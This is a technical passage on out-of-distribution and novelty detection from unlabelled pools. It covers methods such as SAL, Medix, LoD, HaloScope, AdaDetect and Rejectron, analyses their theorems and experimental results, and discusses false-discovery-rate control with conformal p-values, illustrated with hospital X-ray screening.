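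Du and colleagues also ran the filter on points in a plane. The known points formed three round clusters, and the pool had 9,000 known and 1,000 unknown points. The filter's error rate for known points among the candidates was 8.4% when the unknown points lay scattered far around the clusters and 6.4% when they formed one distant cluster.

### What the theorems say

Theorem 1 bounds the filter's two errors. With probability at least 0.9,

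share of known inputs selected ≤ 8βR*/T + O(√(d/n) / T) + O(√(d/((1 − π)m)) / T)

share of unknown inputs missed ≤ δ(T) + O(√(d/n) / π) + O(√(max(d, Δ²/π²)/((1 − π)m)) / π)

where

δ(T) = max(0, 1 − Δ/π) / (1 − T/M) and Δ = 0.98η²ζ² − 8βR*

The symbols have these meanings:

- R* is the lowest average loss that the classifier could achieve on known inputs.
- β limits how quickly gradients change as the weights change.
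- d is the number of weights, n the size of the training set and m the size of the pool.
- M is an upper limit on the score.
- ζ is the *discrepancy*. The average gradients of known inputs and of the pool must differ by more than ζ, for every setting of the weights that classifies known inputs well enough.
- η is a constant between 0 and 1 that the proof can choose, within limits.

The O(·) terms shrink as the sample sizes grow. With unlimited data, the first bound reduces to 8βR*/T, which is small if the classifier can fit known inputs almost perfectly, because their gradients are then close to zero. The second bound reduces to δ(T), which depends on how much the unknown inputs shift the pool's average gradient.

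Theorem 2 gives a sufficient condition for δ(T) to be zero:

ζ ≥ 2.011 · √(8βR*) + 1.011 · √π

If R* is zero and π is 0.1, the discrepancy ζ must be at least 1.011 × √0.1, or about 0.32. The theorem also gives a bound when Δ is slightly below π. If Δ is at least (1 − ε)π, then δ(T) is at most ε/(1 − T/M). With CIFAR-100 as the known data, Textures as the unknown and π = 0.5, Du and colleagues measured a ζ of 2.49, well above the required 0.71. They concluded that the condition is easy to meet in practice.

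The condition gets harder to meet as unknown inputs become rarer. The required ζ falls with √π, but the actual discrepancy falls faster, in proportion to π. This is because the pool is a mixture, so its average gradient differs from that of known inputs by π times the difference between the average gradients of unknown and known inputs. To reach the required ζ, those two averages must be 3.2 apart when π is 0.1 and 10.1 apart when π is 0.01.

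The proof also contains an error. It divides every score by M to bring the scores between 0 and 1, but doesn't divide its lower bound on the unknown inputs' average score. Correcting this changes Δ/π in δ(T) to Δ/(πM) and makes the required discrepancy 0.32√M at π = 0.1. The theorem's assumptions limit every gradient to a length of √(M/2), so two average gradients can be at most √(2M) apart. At π = 0.1, ζ therefore can't exceed 0.14√M, which is too small to meet the corrected condition. The condition can be met only when more than half the pool is unknown. At π = 0.1, the corrected bound on missed unknown inputs is never below 80%.

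Theorem 3 concerns the final detector. Its *risk* is its average loss on known inputs plus its average loss on unknown ones, and L is the largest possible loss on one input. With probability at least 0.89,

risk ≤ lowest possible risk + 3.5L · δ(T)/(1 − δ(T)) + 9(1 − π)LβR* / (π(1 − δ(T))T) + sampling error

The term with 3.5L covers the unknown inputs that the filter missed. The next term covers the known inputs that it selected by mistake, which do more damage when π is small because there are fewer unknown inputs to outweigh them. The theorem relies on δ(T), so the error in the earlier proof affects it too.

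The sample sizes are a further obstacle. Theorem 3 requires, up to constant factors, at least

n = d / min(π, Δ)² and m = (d + Δ) / (π²(1 − π) · min(π, Δ)²)

The main experiments used a network with about 2.2 million weights. If π is 0.1, Δ is at least 0.1 and the constants are 1, the theorem requires about 220 million training images and 24 billion pool images. Du and colleagues trained on 25,000 images. If we count only the 12,800 weights of the final layer, the theorem still requires 1.3 million training images and about 140 million pool images.

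The probabilities are fixed too, so a user can't accept a looser bound to get more certainty. Even if every condition held, a hospital that refitted the detector each week could expect the filter's guarantee to fail in up to five weeks a year.

### The filter's measured errors

The filter performed much better than the corrected theory can guarantee. The table shows results for CIFAR-100 and Textures. The share of candidates that were unknown follows from the two error rates. The last column shows how many unknown images the final detector missed when it accepted 95% of known ones.

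| Unknown share of pool | Unknown missed by filter | Known selected by filter | Unknown share of candidates | Unknown missed by detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37% | 3.1% | 52% | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 3.7% | 68% | 5.7% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 4.5% | 81% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4.7% | 94% | 5.6% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 4.8% | 99% | 5.9% |

At π = 0.1, the filter missed 30% of the unknown images, yet the detector trained on its candidates missed only 5.7% of new ones. A detector can learn the general appearance of texture photographs without seeing every example. Known images among the candidates also do little harm, probably because the training set contains many similar images with the correct label. At π = 0.05, almost half the candidates were known, but the detector did about as well as before.

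The experiments don't include smaller shares. If 1% of the hospital's pool showed a new disease and the filter's error rates were the same as at 5%, only about 17% of the candidates would show the disease.

The filter also depends on the classifier's accuracy, because it uses predicted labels. With CIFAR-10, which is easier to classify, it missed 17% of Textures images and selected 1.8% of known images. When Du and colleagues gave the CIFAR-100 pool random labels instead of predicted ones, the final detector's average miss rate over five image collections rose from 1.9% to 57.4%.

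Further tests on the same collections show that both stages matter. Using the filter's score as the detector, without the second stage, gave an average miss rate of 33.6%. Keeping the second stage but selecting candidates with GradNorm, an earlier score based on the length of a gradient, gave 23.8%.

### SAL compared with WOODS

Du and colleagues followed the experimental design of the WOODS paper, with 25,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images and π = 0.1. Each pool took its unknown images from one collection, and the test used new images from the same collection. The table gives the percentage of unknown images missed when the detector accepted 95% of known ones.

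| Unknown images | WOODS | SAL |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Places365 | 29.58 | 3.53 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Textures | 9.12 | 5.73 |
| Average | 7.80 | 1.88 |

SAL's average AUROC was 0.995, against 0.974 for WOODS. Places365 accounts for 5.2 of the 5.9 points by which SAL lowered the average miss rate. WOODS already missed hardly anything on three of the other collections. The average miss rate of 7.80% given for WOODS matches the earlier result for the variant WOODS-alt, not the 11.5% for the main version.

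SAL also outperformed WOODS on Places365 at other shares of unknown images. It missed 6.2% of the unknown images at π = 0.05 and 1.3% at π = 0.5, while WOODS missed 32.7% and 21.9%. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the average miss rate over the five collections was 0.7% for SAL and 3.8% for WOODS. SAL was slightly less accurate than WOODS at classifying known images, with 73.7% against 75.2% on CIFAR-100 and 93.7% against 94.8% on CIFAR-10.

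On CIFAR-100, switching from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 lowered SAL's average miss rate from 5.1% to 1.6% and that of WOODS from 11.6% to 8.3%.

Near OOD images were much harder to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, CIFAR-100 as the unknown data and π = 0.1, SAL missed 24.5% of unknown images and WOODS missed 38.9%. When the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 were known and the last 50 were unknown, SAL missed 29.7% and WOODS missed 41.3%.

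On that split SAL's AUROC was 0.93, compared with the 0.81 that Țifrea and colleagues reported for ERD and the 0.74 that Choi and colleagues reported for DCM. But WOODS also reached 0.90, so much of the difference may come from the experimental setup. Du and colleagues used a different network and don't state the size of the pool for this test. A fair comparison would need to run all four methods on the same pool.

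### Outliers absent from the pool

Du and colleagues tested SAL on kinds of unknown input that its pool lacked. They used random pictures as the unknown images in the CIFAR-10 pool, then tested on other collections. The table again gives the percentage of unknown images missed. The last column shows SAL's result from the earlier experiments, in which each pool contained images from the test collection.

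| Test images | WOODS | SAL | SAL with matching pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 5.7 | 4.9 | 0.02 |
| Places365 | 19.1 | 14.8 | 2.6 |
| LSUN, cropped | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.07 |
| LSUN, resized | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.01 |
| Textures | 17.9 | 11.6 | 0.9 |

SAL still detected most of the new outliers, but it missed many more than when the pool contained outliers of the same kind. Its advantage over WOODS was also smaller and depended on the measure. SAL had a lower average miss rate (7.5% against 9.6%), but WOODS had a slightly higher average AUROC (0.979 against 0.975).

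The random pictures cover a wide range of subjects, which probably helped both methods. A narrower pool gave worse results even when the test images were closely related to it. With CIFAR-100 as known data, Du and colleagues fitted SAL on cropped photographs from TinyImageNet and tested it on resized ones from the same collection. SAL missed 43.1% of them, compared with 72.3% for STEP. When the resized photographs were used for fitting and the cropped ones for testing, SAL missed 19.3% and STEP 48.7%.

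### Medix and the median

SAL squares each projection, so a few extreme gradients can determine the direction it uses. In *Medix*, Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025) replaced this step with one based on medians, which respond much less to extreme values.

Medix computes the same gradients and the same reference as SAL. It then takes the median of the pool's gradients for each weight and measures the distance between these medians and the reference. It calculates how much removing each input on its own would shrink this distance, removes the k inputs with the largest effect, adds them to the candidates and repeats. The process stops when no removal would change the distance by more than a small amount ε, or after a maximum number of rounds. Medix then uses the candidates to train the same kind of detector as SAL.

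Suppose that, for one weight, nine known inputs have gradients of −0.4, −0.3 and so on up to 0.4, and one unknown input has a gradient of 10. The mean of all ten is 1, but the median is 0.05. Removing the unknown input brings the median to 0, but so does removing any known input with a gradient above the median, such as the one at 0.4. A single weight therefore isn't enough to identify the unknown input. Medix has to combine many weights, and it works best when, for most of them, an unknown input's gradient is on the side of the median towards which the median has shifted.

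Abbas and colleagues prove two bounds, but for an ideal filter instead of this step-by-step procedure. The ideal filter knows how many known inputs the pool contains. It examines every subset of that size and keeps the one whose medians lie closest to the reference. With unlimited data, the share of known inputs that it discards is at most

π / (1 − π)

If the average gradients of known and unknown inputs are also very far apart, the share of unknown inputs that it keeps is at most

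(1 − π) / (2π)

At π = 0.1, the first bound is 11% and the second is 450%, so the second guarantees nothing. At π = 0.5, they are 100% and 50%. A filter that kept the same number of inputs at random would, on average, discard a share π of the known inputs and keep a share 1 − π of the unknown ones. For every π up to 0.5, the range that the second theorem covers, neither bound is lower than the corresponding random error rate. The bound on discarded known inputs follows from the size of the subset, not from medians, because each unknown input that the filter keeps displaces one known input.

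The case for Medix therefore rests on its experiments, which used π = 0.5. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, Medix missed an average of 0.8% of unknown images, and WOODS missed 3.4%. With CIFAR-100, the results on the five collections average 5.0% for Medix and 6.7% for WOODS, although the paper gives the Medix average as 5.4%.

Abbas and colleagues cite SAL as the only earlier method of this kind with a theoretical foundation, but they leave it out of their results tables. Du and colleagues had already tested SAL on CIFAR-100 with the same share of unknown inputs, and their figures for WOODS are identical to those in the Medix paper. SAL had an average miss rate of 1.4% and beat Medix on all five collections. On Places365, for example, SAL missed 1.3% and Medix missed 16.0%. These results give no reason to prefer medians to SAL's singular vector.

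Medix did better than WOODS in some harder tests. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and random pictures in the pool, Medix missed 41.3% of house numbers, while WOODS missed 69.4%. With a larger network, ResNet-50, Medix missed 4.1% of Places365 images and WOODS missed 47.9%. But with ImageNet-1K as the known data and Textures as the unknown, WOODS did slightly better, missing 5.4% while Medix missed 7.5%.

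Abbas and colleagues also tested a crude filter that selected the images with the lowest top class probability. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the resulting detector missed 35.4% of house-number images, compared with 0.2% for Medix. As in SAL's test with GradNorm, poor filtering led to a poor detector.

Abbas and colleagues chose Medix's k and ε to maximise detection performance, which requires labelled unknown images. They considered values of k from 4,000 to 20,000. If only 100 X-rays in a pool of 10,000 showed a new disease, and the filter removed even 4,000 as likely unknowns, at least 3,900 of those would be ordinary. A hospital would have to choose a much smaller k, and so would need a rough idea of π. The filter is also slow, taking 75 to 91 minutes for about 15,000 images on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

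### Clustering the losses instead of setting a threshold

In *LoD*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) raise two objections to filters such as SAL's. The classifier behind the filter was trained only on known inputs, so it tends to treat unknown inputs as known. Without a clean sample of unknown inputs, users also have little basis for choosing the filter's threshold.

LoD gives every pool input the same new label, class K + 1, and trains a classifier on the K known classes and this extra one. As in ERD, the network fits the new label more easily on unknown inputs than on known ones, so unknown inputs have lower losses during training. LoD averages each pool input's loss over all epochs, then uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the inputs into two groups by their average loss. The group with the lower losses becomes the candidates, and LoD trains a detector on them in the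 same way as SAL.

Each training batch contains at least as many labelled images as pool images, so that correct labels outweigh wrong ones for the known classes. Geng and colleagues argue that the unknown images can then influence the classifier along with the known ones, which answers their first objection.

The clustering removes the threshold but assumes that the two groups correspond to known and unknown inputs. K-means always returns two groups, even in a week with no new disease, and it may split the known inputs when unknown ones are rare. Suppose 9,900 ordinary X-rays have average losses spread evenly from 2 to 4, and 100 X-rays of a new disease have an average loss of 1. The best split under the K-means objective is close to 3, so nearly 5,000 ordinary X-rays would become candidates. SAL's threshold at least limits the share of known inputs that the filter selects.

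### Filtering the outputs of language models

*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) uses the same two stages to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. The pool consists of the model's unlabelled answers, and π is the share that are hallucinated. The mixture equation is the same, with hallucinated answers in place of unknown inputs.

HaloScope takes the model's internal representation of each question and answer, a list of numbers called an *embedding*. It subtracts the pool's average embedding from each one and finds the top singular vectors of the resulting matrix. An answer's score is the average of its squared projections onto these vectors, giving more weight to the directions in which the pool varies most. HaloScope treats answers that score above a threshold as candidate hallucinations, and it then trains a small network to separate them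 from the rest.

Unlike SAL, HaloScope has no clean training set as a reference. It assumes that hallucinated answers lie further from the pool's average than truthful ones, which is plausible if most answers are truthful. If most were hallucinated, the average would move towards them, and the truthful answers might get the higher scores. HaloScope also uses 100 labelled question-answer pairs to choose the threshold, the number of vectors and the layer of the model that supplies the embeddings, so it isn't fully unsupervised.

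Du, Xiao and Li tested HaloScope on held-out questions from four datasets, using answers from the language model LLaMA-2-7b-chat. They counted an answer as truthful if it scored high enough on an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common misconceptions, HaloScope's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the best earlier method and 0.81 for a classifier trained on labelled answers. On TyDiQA-GP, a reading comprehension dataset, HaloScope reached 0.94, compared with 0.80 for the best earlier method. On the other two datasets, it beat the best earlier method by less than 0.02.

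## Limiting the share of false alarms among the flagged inputs

In the Gaussian example, 45 of the 109 flagged inputs (41%) were known, even though the false-alarm rate was 5%. Multiple-testing methods let the user limit the average of this share, which is called the false discovery rate (FDR). The guarantee applies to the pool itself and holds for samples of any size.

### Conformal p-values

The hospital first sets aside some X-rays of familiar diseases, the *held-back set*, and keeps them out of the detector's training. It then ranks each pool X-ray's score among the held-back scores. With ℓ held-back inputs, the *conformal p-value* of a pool input is

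p = (1 + number of held-back inputs that score at least as high) / (ℓ + 1)

With 99 held-back X-rays, a pool X-ray that outscores all of them has a p-value of 0.01, and one that outscores all but 24 has a p-value of 0.25.

If a pool X-ray shows a familiar disease, it comes from the same distribution as the 99 held-back X-rays, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking. Its p-value therefore has a 5% chance of being 0.05 or lower. This holds for any distribution of known inputs and any detector, however poor.

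### The Benjamini–Hochberg rule

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a rule for choosing a cut-off when there are many p-values. For a pool of m inputs and a target FDR of α, the user sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values.

Suppose the pool has 20 X-rays and α is 0.1, so the limit for rank k is 0.005k. The table shows the six lowest p-values. The other 14 are above 0.1, the highest limit.

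| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.030 |

The largest rank whose p-value is within its limit is 4, so the rule flags four X-rays. If all 20 were familiar, about 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 of them would have a p-value of 0.02 or lower by chance. That is 10% of the four flagged. The limits keep this ratio at or below α for any k.

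That reasoning treats averages as if they were exact. A proof also has to account for the fact that all the p-values depend on the same held-back set. If the held-back X-rays happen to score low, every pool X-ray gets a lower p-value. This dependence makes some standard tests unreliable. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies Fisher's combination test, which the hospital might use to check whether a pool contains any unknown inputs. With large samples and a pool three times the size of the held-back set, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time.

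The Benjamini–Hochberg rule survives. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values tend to rise and fall together in a way that the rule is known to tolerate. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, gave a more direct proof, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Take one known input from the pool and put its score together with the ℓ held-back scores. Keep all other pool scores fixed. Each of the ℓ + 1 scores is equally likely to belong to the chosen input.
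2. Let K be the number of inputs that the rule would flag if the chosen input had the highest of these ℓ + 1 scores.
3. Whenever the rule flags the chosen input, it flags exactly K inputs in total. Moving that input to the top can lower the p-values only of inputs that already score at least as high as it does, and the rule has flagged those anyway.
4. The rule can therefore flag the chosen input only if its p-value is at most αK/m, which has a probability of at most αK/m. When this happens, the input makes up 1/K of the flagged inputs. On average, it adds at most α/m to the false share.

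The pool contains (1 − π)m known inputs, so the FDR is at most α(1 − π). The proof places no conditions on the scores of unknown inputs, and the user doesn't need to know π.

If half the pool is unknown, a target of 0.1 gives an FDR of at most 0.05, which is stricter than the user asked for. John Storey's correction estimates the known share from the number of large p-values, which unknown inputs should rarely have, and raises the target accordingly. Bates and colleagues proved that the FDR stays below α with this correction too.

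### AdaDetect

Bates and colleagues trained their detectors on known inputs only, so the score can't adapt to the new disease. A classifier trained to separate the training set from the pool could adapt, but if it memorises the pool, it will score familiar X-rays there higher than the held-back ones, which it has never seen. The p-values of those familiar X-rays in the pool will then be too low, and the guarantee will fail.

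AdaDetect, the method that Marandon and colleagues introduced, avoids this by putting the held-back inputs on the same side as the pool:

1. Split the known inputs into a training part and a held-back part.
2. Train a classifier to separate the training part from the held-back inputs and the pool, mixed together under one label.
3. Score each held-back and pool input by the classifier's probability that it belongs to the mixed set.
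4. Compute conformal p-values from these scores and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg rule.

The classifier now cannot distinguish a held-back X-ray from a known one in the pool, so it is equally likely to memorise either. The formal condition is that the score function stays the same however the held-back and pool inputs are shuffled together. A known pool input is then still equally likely to take any rank among the held-back ones, so the proof above applies unchanged. The earlier guarantees for pool-based classifiers weaken as networks become more flexible, but this one holds for any network. A network that memorises everything gives all inputs in the mixed set nearly the same score, so it detects fewer unknown inputs, but the FDR stays under control.

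A user can easily break the condition by accident, for example by centring the features on the average of all known inputs. The held-back inputs contribute to that average but the pool inputs don't, so the two are no longer interchangeable. A user also breaks the condition by trying several classifiers on the pool and keeping the one that flags the most inputs. Marandon and colleagues offer a safe version of this search. It uses part of the training data as a temporary held-back set and combines the real held-back inputs with the pool. It then picks the classifier that flags the most inputs in this combined pool and applies it to the original problem.

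### How many unknown inputs AdaDetect finds

AdaDetect's detection rate depends on how well the classifier ranks inputs by the density ratio, which gives the best ranking here for the same reason as before. Adding held-back inputs to the pool doesn't change the ideal ranking, but it makes that ranking harder to learn because a smaller share of the mixed set is unknown. For example, if 100 of the 1,000 inputs in the pool are unknown, adding 1,000 held-back inputs lowers the unknown share from 10% to 5%. The ranking also depends on the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, leads to a score that rises with the density ratio. Under the hinge loss of support vector machines, the ideal classifier only indicates which side of a boundary an input is on, so it can't rank inputs on the same side.

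For one idealised version of the classifier, Marandon and colleagues prove that the detection rate falls short of the best in its family by at most a constant times

(1/γ) · √((V + log(1/δ)) / min(k, ℓ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here γ is the unknown share of the mixed set, k is the size of the training part and V is the VC dimension. With γ = 0.05, V = 10, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 held-back inputs, the bound is about 2.3 even if the constant is 1, so it guarantees nothing. The FDR guarantee has no such problem with small samples.

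The main experiments used six datasets, each with 4,000 known inputs for training, 1,000 held back, and a test pool of 1,000 inputs, 10% of them unknown. The target FDR was 0.1. The table gives the share of unknown inputs detected, averaged over 100 runs. The first column of results is for an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, trained only on known inputs.

| Dataset | Isolation forest | AdaDetect, random forest | AdaDetect, neural network | AdaDetect, support vector machine |
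|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle (9 features) | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Credit card fraud (30) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Network intrusions (40) | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Mammography (6) | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Musk (166) | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Handwritten digits, 4s known and 9s unknown | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

Learning from the pool usually helped a lot, but the best classifier varied between datasets. On the digits, a convolutional network raised AdaDetect's detection rate to 93%. A similar network trained only on known digits had a detection rate of 3%, so most of the gain came from the pool rather than the network.

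The average false share for AdaDetect was never above 0.09, the theorem's limit when π is 0.1. However, the FDR is an average over many pools, and the false share in a single pool can be higher. With the random forest on the shuttle data, the false share had a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The detection rate can vary much more. For example, the neural network found 52% of network intrusions on average, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points.

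Part of this variation comes from the random split into training and held-back inputs. A user could also try many splits and report only the result they liked best, which would void the guarantee. Bashari and others later proposed averaging the evidence over many splits to make the outcome more stable. In *Full conformal novelty detection*, Lee, Popov and Ren (2025) point out that this averaging weakens the evidence for all but the clearest unknown inputs.

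Lee and colleagues remove the split. The simplest form of their method trains an outlier detector on all known and pool inputs together, without labels for which are which, and then uses every known input for comparison. More elaborate forms train a separate score for each pool input. The proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg rule no longer applies to these forms, so Lee and colleagues replace p-values with *e-values*, non-negative numbers whose average for a known input is at most 1. A matching rule flags the k inputs with the highest e-values if each is at least m/(αk), and it controls the FDR however the e-values depend on one another.

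In simulations with 150 known inputs, 50 features and pools that were 20% or 40% unknown, the simplest form detected the most unknown inputs and AdaDetect detected the fewest. After the split, AdaDetect had at most about 112 known inputs to train on, far fewer than the 4,000 in its own experiments. A hospital with thousands of diagnosed X-rays is closer to those experiments.

### Why the rule may flag nothing

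The guarantee doesn't ensure that the detector flags any given fraction of the unknown inputs, since a detector that never flags anything has an FDR of zero. Liu and colleagues' threshold for a target detection rate, by contrast, limits misses but allows any number of false alarms.

A small held-back set can by itself prevent detection. With 99 held-back X-rays, no p-value is below 0.01. In a pool of 1,000 with α = 0.1, the limit for rank k is k/10,000, which reaches 0.01 only at k = 100, so the rule flags either nothing or at least 100 X-rays. Suppose 50 X-rays show the new disease and a perfect detector ranks them all above every familiar one. They all get a p-value of 0.01, but the rule can flag them only if at least 50 familiar X-rays also outscore the entire held-back set, which would happen about 0.6% of the time.

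Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, give the general formula. The smallest number of inputs that the rule can flag is

m / (α(ℓ + 1)), rounded up

With 1,000 held-back inputs and a pool of 1,000, this minimum is ten. A perfect detector finds all the unknown inputs if the pool contains ten, but if it contains five, no detector can find more than 3.1% of them on average. The hospital would need to hold back almost 100,000 X-rays to be able to flag a single one in a weekly pool of 10,000. Marandon and colleagues recommend holding back as many inputs as the pool contains, which makes the minimum about ten at a target of 0.1.

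More held-back data doesn't help if the known and unknown inputs overlap too much. In the Gaussian example with π = 0.1, suppose the hospital knows the ideal score and has unlimited held-back data. At α = 0.1, the threshold would rise from 1.645 to about 2.85. In a pool of 1,000, the detector would then flag about 20 of the 100 unknown inputs and two known ones. The share of false alarms falls from 41% to 9%, but the detection rate also falls, from 64% to 20%. With π = 0.01, the threshold would be about 4.1, and the detector would flag fewer than 2% of unknown inputs.

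Hennhöfer and Preisach express this as a condition on the score. With unlimited data, the rule can flag inputs beyond a threshold only if unknown inputs exceed it at least

1 + (1/α − 1) / π

times as often as known ones. With α = 0.1, this factor is 91 for π = 0.1 and 901 for π = 0.01. AUROC says little about whether a detector meets the condition, because only the most extreme thresholds matter here. In their simulations, detectors with the same AUROC differed in detection rate by tens of percentage points.

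A guarantee that holds for most individual held-back sets makes detection harder still. The FDR limit holds on average over held-back sets, but a hospital may use the same set for months. With 100 held-back inputs, a p-value cut-off of 0.1 flags more than 15% of later known inputs for about one set in 20. For scores trained without the pool, Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values upwards so that they are valid for a chosen share of held-back sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 held-back inputs, the adjustment raises the lowest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. In a pool of 1,000 at α = 0.1, the rule must then flag at least 46 inputs or none, compared with at least ten or none before.

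### Known inputs that have drifted

The proof assumes that the known inputs in the pool follow the same distribution as the held-back ones. If the pool comes from a new scanner, its known X-rays may score higher than the held-back ones, especially with AdaDetect, whose classifier would learn to recognise the new scanner. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule might then flag most of the pool.

Such drift is common even without a change of equipment. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, calibrated detectors on training data to a false-alarm rate of 10% but measured an average rate of 19.4% on test data.

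One remedy is to weight the held-back inputs. Suppose 20% of the held-back X-rays come from patients over 70, but this group now makes up 40% of patients with familiar diseases. Each held-back X-ray from an older patient gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each of the others gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If w is the pool X-ray's own weight, its weighted p-value is

p = (w + total weight of held-back inputs that score at least as high) / (w + total weight of all held-back inputs)

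This is valid for a single X-ray if the weights are right and familiar X-rays within each age group still look the same. The weights can't correct for a scanner whose images are unlike any in the held-back set, because the method needs the old and new distributions to overlap (*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, 2026).

Weighting also invalidates the proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, because the ℓ + 1 scores are no longer equally likely to belong to the chosen input. The rule had kept the FDR below its target in simulations, so it was unclear whether the FDR could exceed the target. *Almost Controlled* (Lim, 2026) shows that it can, with a counterexample from a closely related selection problem. With 80 held-back inputs, a pool of eight and a target of 0.1, the FDR is 0.114. The example relies on extreme weights, the largest being 137 times the smallest.

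Lim also proves an upper limit on the excess, but it is loose. For the two age groups above, with 10,000 held-back X-rays and a pool of 1,000, the limit on the FDR is greater than 1. In a simplified model, the worst cases that Lim found by numerical search suggest that the excess is less than 30% of the target, which would keep the FDR below 0.13. A user who needs certainty can lower α by an amount that Lim derives, or use a different procedure. Lee and colleagues prove that a weighted version of their e-values controls the FDR exactly, and *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (2025) extends its guarantee to the same kind of drift. Both guarantees assume that the user knows the correct weights, but the hospital would have to estimate them, and errors can raise the FDR.

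### Unknown inputs in the held-back set

The held-back set may also contain unknown inputs that nobody noticed, which makes the detector too cautious about flagging inputs. Suppose 30 of 1,000 held-back X-rays show the new disease but were misdiagnosed with an old one, and all 30 score higher than the 970 familiar ones. A pool X-ray that scores higher than every familiar X-ray but lower than these 30 gets a p-value of 31/1,001, or 0.031, instead of about 0.001.

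Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that this is the usual outcome. If the held-back set contains n₀ known and n₁ unknown inputs, the probability that a known input gets a p-value of α or lower is at most

α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) · (1 − α − F)

where F is the expected share of the held-back unknown inputs that score at or below the cut-off. The false-alarm rate stays below α as long as F is less than 1 − α, which holds when unknown inputs tend to score higher than known ones. If the detector is so poor that they score lower, contamination can push false alarms above α. The theorem covers the false-alarm rate for one input at a time, so it doesn't by itself limit the FDR over a pool.

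Cleaning the held-back set by removing its highest-scoring inputs also removes unusual known inputs. The remaining ones then look more ordinary than the known inputs in the pool, and false alarms rise. Bashari and colleagues instead have experts label the 50 highest-scoring held-back inputs and remove only those that are unknown. They tested both approaches with CIFAR-10 as the known data and six other image collections as the unknown data, at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. The last two columns give the detection rate relative to that of the uncleaned set.

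| Unknown share of held-back set | False alarms, no cleaning | False alarms, top scores removed | False alarms, 50 labels | Relative detection, 50 labels | Relative detection, perfectly clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.52 | 1.55 |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.79 | 1.96 |

Fifty labels recovered most of the lost detections without raising false alarms above the target. Labelling a random sample of 50 inputs instead, and using only the known ones as the held-back set, led to no detections. With at most 50 inputs in the held-back set, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.02, which is above the 1% cut-off.

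*When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) analyses cleaning without labels. After trimming, the p-values are exactly valid for inputs that resemble those left in the set, but those left may differ from the known inputs in the pool. Trimming can still work if the score used to remove inputs picks out unknown ones but is unrelated to the detector's score among known ones. The hospital can't confirm that this condition holds from the share of unknown inputs alone, so it would do better to have its experts check the highest-scoring held-back X-rays.

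## Abstaining where equally good classifiers disagree

AdaDetect limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about the inputs it leaves unflagged. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for those inputs too. Its classifier may *reject* (decline to label) an input. The classifier makes few mistakes on the pool inputs it accepts, even if an adversary chose them, and it rejects few known inputs.

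The classifier needs both the option to reject inputs and access to the unlabelled test pool. An adversary who finds one image that a classifier gets wrong can send thousands of copies of it. A detector that judges images one at a time treats every copy like the first, but a detector that uses the whole pool can identify the copies as a suspicious cluster.

### How Rejectron works

The algorithm, Rejectron, starts with a fixed class of classifiers that label each input 0 or 1. It assumes that one of them, f, labels every input correctly.

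1. Fit a classifier h from the class that labels the whole training set correctly.
2. Search the class for a *rival*, which agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on as many accepted pool inputs as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the pool, reject all inputs on which the two disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to label the inputs that remain.

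Each round rejects more than a share ε of the pool, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

Suppose a blood test gives a whole number, and patients are ill if their number lies in some unknown interval. The training set has ill patients at 4, 5 and 6 and healthy ones at 1, 2, 9 and 10. The classifier h labels 4 to 6 as ill. Of the 20 patients in the pool, ten have values from the training set, one is at 3, five are at 7 or 8 and four are at 30. Let ε be 0.1.

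The interval from 3 to 8 also fits the training set, but it disagrees with h on six patients, or 30% of the pool. Rejectron therefore rejects the patients with values 3, 7 and 8. No other interval that fits the training set disagrees with h on any of the remaining patients, so the algorithm stops.

It accepts the four patients at 30 and labels them healthy, though they are far from all the training data. Any interval containing both 6 and 30 would also contain 9 and 10, where the training patients were healthy. A density-ratio detector would flag these four patients first.

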